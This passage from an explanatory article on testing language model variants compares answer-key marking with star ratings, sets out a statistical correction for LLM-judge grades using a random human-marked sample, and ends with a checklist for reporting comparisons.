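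Min and colleagues also built a program that splits and checks the text automatically, and its estimates came within two percentage points of the human scores. Some current tests penalize false claims more heavily. Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark by the company Harvey compares each piece of work with the task's source documents. Three judges grade it point by point, but work with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This makes sense for legal documents, because one invented precedent can ruin the whole document. For a travel guide, the share of true claims is probably more informative.

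Many testers can avoid the problem by asking questions with short answers. Ninety dates and names are much easier to check than twenty essays. But if people will use the variant to write long reports, the test should include some, because a model can state a fact correctly in a short answer and still get it wrong in a long text.

### Keeping stars for style

Stars can still record how clear, pleasant or useful an answer is, but they should go in a separate column and ideally come from someone who hasn't seen the accuracy marks. Adding the stars to the accuracy marks would repeat the problem with the Which? scores, in which good marks for clarity could make up for a false answer.

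Usefulness is harder to separate from accuracy, since a false answer is rarely useful. A developer can get around this by comparing the stars only on questions that both variants got right. In the invented comparison, these are questions 2, 5, 8, 9 and 10, on which A averages 4.4 stars and B averages 3.8. So the rater preferred A's style even when neither answer contained an error. The developer could then keep B for its facts and try a system prompt that makes it write more like A.

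### Six hours, spent in two ways

Suppose the testers have six hours of working time in total. They could have three raters give stars to twenty answers, ten from each variant, and spend six minutes on each:

3 raters × 20 answers × 6 minutes = 360 minutes

Or one person could write a key for 90 short questions, at two minutes each, and then mark both variants' answers, at one minute each:

90 questions × (2 + 1 + 1) minutes = 360 minutes

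| | Star ratings | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10 | 90 |
| What the result measures | three people's impressions | share of right answers |
| 95% interval if 80% of answers are right | 49% to 94% | 71% to 87% |

The interval in the middle column assumes that someone also fact-checks the ten questions.

The difference between the variants also becomes clearer with more questions. Of the ten questions, B alone was right on three and A alone was right on one, which gave a p-value of 0.625. If the same proportions held over 90 questions, the split would be 27 to 9 and the p-value would be 0.004. However, 90 questions are somewhat too few to reliably detect a difference between 80% and 90% accuracy.

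All the times are assumptions, and they affect the comparison. If a star rating took only one minute, the three raters could cover 60 questions in six hours, but they would have no time to look anything up. If each key took five minutes because the sources were hard to find, the person marking could cover about 50 questions, and the interval would be 67% to 89%. That would still measure accuracy much better than ten questions do.

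The key can also be reused, as long as the developer doesn't tune the variants on its questions. Marking a third variant takes another 90 minutes, while the three star raters would need another three hours to rate its ten answers.

One person's marks may contain mistakes. Dropping five of the 90 questions frees 20 minutes, enough for a second person to mark 20 of the answers independently. If the two disagree on several, the rules are probably unclear. Min and colleagues did the same with 10% of their data, and their checkers agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the system.

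### Can a language model do the marking?

A language model can mark thousands of answers with little human work, but its marks may be wrong. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) proposes a two-stage design that keeps people's marks in the calculation and uses them to correct the model's. Researchers often discard the human marks after using them to check a sample of the model's marks and reporting that the two agree well enough.

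1. The tester decides how many answers people would have to mark if there were no automated grader.
2. A small trial shows how well the grader's marks predict human marks.
3. The grader marks every answer.
4. People mark a random sample of the same answers.
5. The tester corrects the grader's average by the average difference between the human marks and the grader's marks in that sample.

If every answer has the same chance of being in the sample, the correction is simple:

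estimate = grader's average on all answers + average of (human mark − grader's mark) in the sample

Suppose the grader marks 1,000 answers and passes 85% of them. People then mark 100 of these, chosen at random, and pass 78. The grader passed 86 of the same 100, so its pass rate was 8 percentage points too high. The corrected estimate for all 1,000 answers is 85% − 8% = 77%.

The correction works on average even if the grader is poor, because the tester controls which answers people mark. If people checked only the answers that looked suspicious, the simple formula would give the wrong result. A poor grader doesn't bias the estimate, but it makes the estimate less precise, so people have to mark more answers. Rearranging Kim's formula gives the number they have to mark:

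*n* = *N* × (1 − *R*²) ÷ (*N* ÷ *T* − *R*²)

*N* is the number of answers the grader marks, and *T* is the number people would have to mark without its help. *R*² is the square of the correlation between the grader's marks and the human ones. In Kim's example, *T* is 200 and *R*² is 0.70. People need to mark 65 answers if the grader marks 2,000, and just over 90 if it marks 400. However many answers the grader marks, people have to mark at least *T* × (1 − *R*²), which is 60 in this case.

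The results therefore depend heavily on how well the grader agrees with people, and some graders agree with them poorly. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small open models as graders in September 2026. Nine people and both models scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, and each model scored every answer three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Yet the correlation with the average human score was only 0.275 for LLaMA-3-8B and 0.340 for Qwen2.5-7B. LLaMA-3-8B was more consistent but less accurate, and its scores were 23 points too high on average.

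A correction like Kim's would remove those 23 points, but it can't make up for a low correlation.

| Grader | Correlation with people | Answers people must mark (*T* = 200, *N* = 2,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Kim's example | 0.84 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, factual questions only | 0.68 | about 113 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all questions | 0.34 | about 179 |

With the weakest of these, the tester would run 2,000 automated gradings to save about 21 human ones. Current large models are probably much better graders than these two, which date from 2024, and the answers came from a version of GPT-2, a very weak model by today's standards. But a newer grader can also be consistent and still disagree with people, so getting the same marks from it twice is no substitute for checking some of them by hand.

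AI graders can also be swayed by good style, as people can. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) found in *Style Outweighs Substance* that AI judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety, and that the judges' preferences did not correlate with direct measures of knowledge. Those judges were choosing the answers they preferred. A grader with an answer key has an easier task, because it only has to decide whether a reply matches the key. Jackson and colleagues use a grader with a key. They tried four and chose the one that agreed best with human marks. Without a key, a grader will probably make some of the same mistakes as a hurried human rater.

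The people who correct the grader also need the answer key. Kim's method treats their marks as correct, so if they mark by impression, the corrected result will measure impressions too.

For short questions, an automated grader hardly helps within the six-hour budget, because writing the answer key takes half the time. If people marked only half of the answers, the tester would have time for 120 questions instead of 90. But even with an *R*² of 0.70, those 120 questions would measure each variant's accuracy only about as precisely as 92 questions marked entirely by people. A grader saves much more time if the key already exists or the answers are long.

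### When to rate a handful of answers

Reading and rating a few answers is still a good way to begin. If a compressed copy of a model produces gibberish or replies in the wrong language, five questions will probably reveal it, and there is no point in writing an answer key for 90 questions.

A first look also shows what kinds of errors to test for. Alansari and Luqman ran their first questions through 17 models and found that plain factual questions caused few problems. The models failed more often on similar names, exact numbers and questions with false premises. They then wrote 500 new questions of these difficult kinds, without looking at particular models' answers. A tester can do the same on a smaller scale. If the first ten answers show that the variants tend to get dates wrong, the real test can include many questions that call for dates. This makes the test better at finding errors,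 but the measured accuracy will be lower than what people see in ordinary use.

The right measure of tone is a person's impression, because no one can look up whether a reply to a complaint sounds sincere or whether a character in a story talks like a real person. For these questions, several raters are more useful than an answer key, ideally people like those who will read the answers.

### What to report

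Anyone who publishes a comparison should state:

- the exact version of each variant, the date, the system prompt, and whether the model could search the web
- how the tester chose the questions, with their full text and the key (or a sample, if the rest will serve in later tests)
- how many times each variant answered each question
- who marked the answers, whether they knew which variant wrote them, and how often two markers agreed
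- the number of right, wrong and unanswered questions for each variant
- how many questions only one of the variants got right, and an interval for the difference
- star ratings in a separate column, with what the stars were supposed to measure
- for an automated grader, which model did the marking, how many answers people checked, and how often they disagreed with it
- the wrong answers themselves, so that readers can judge how serious they are
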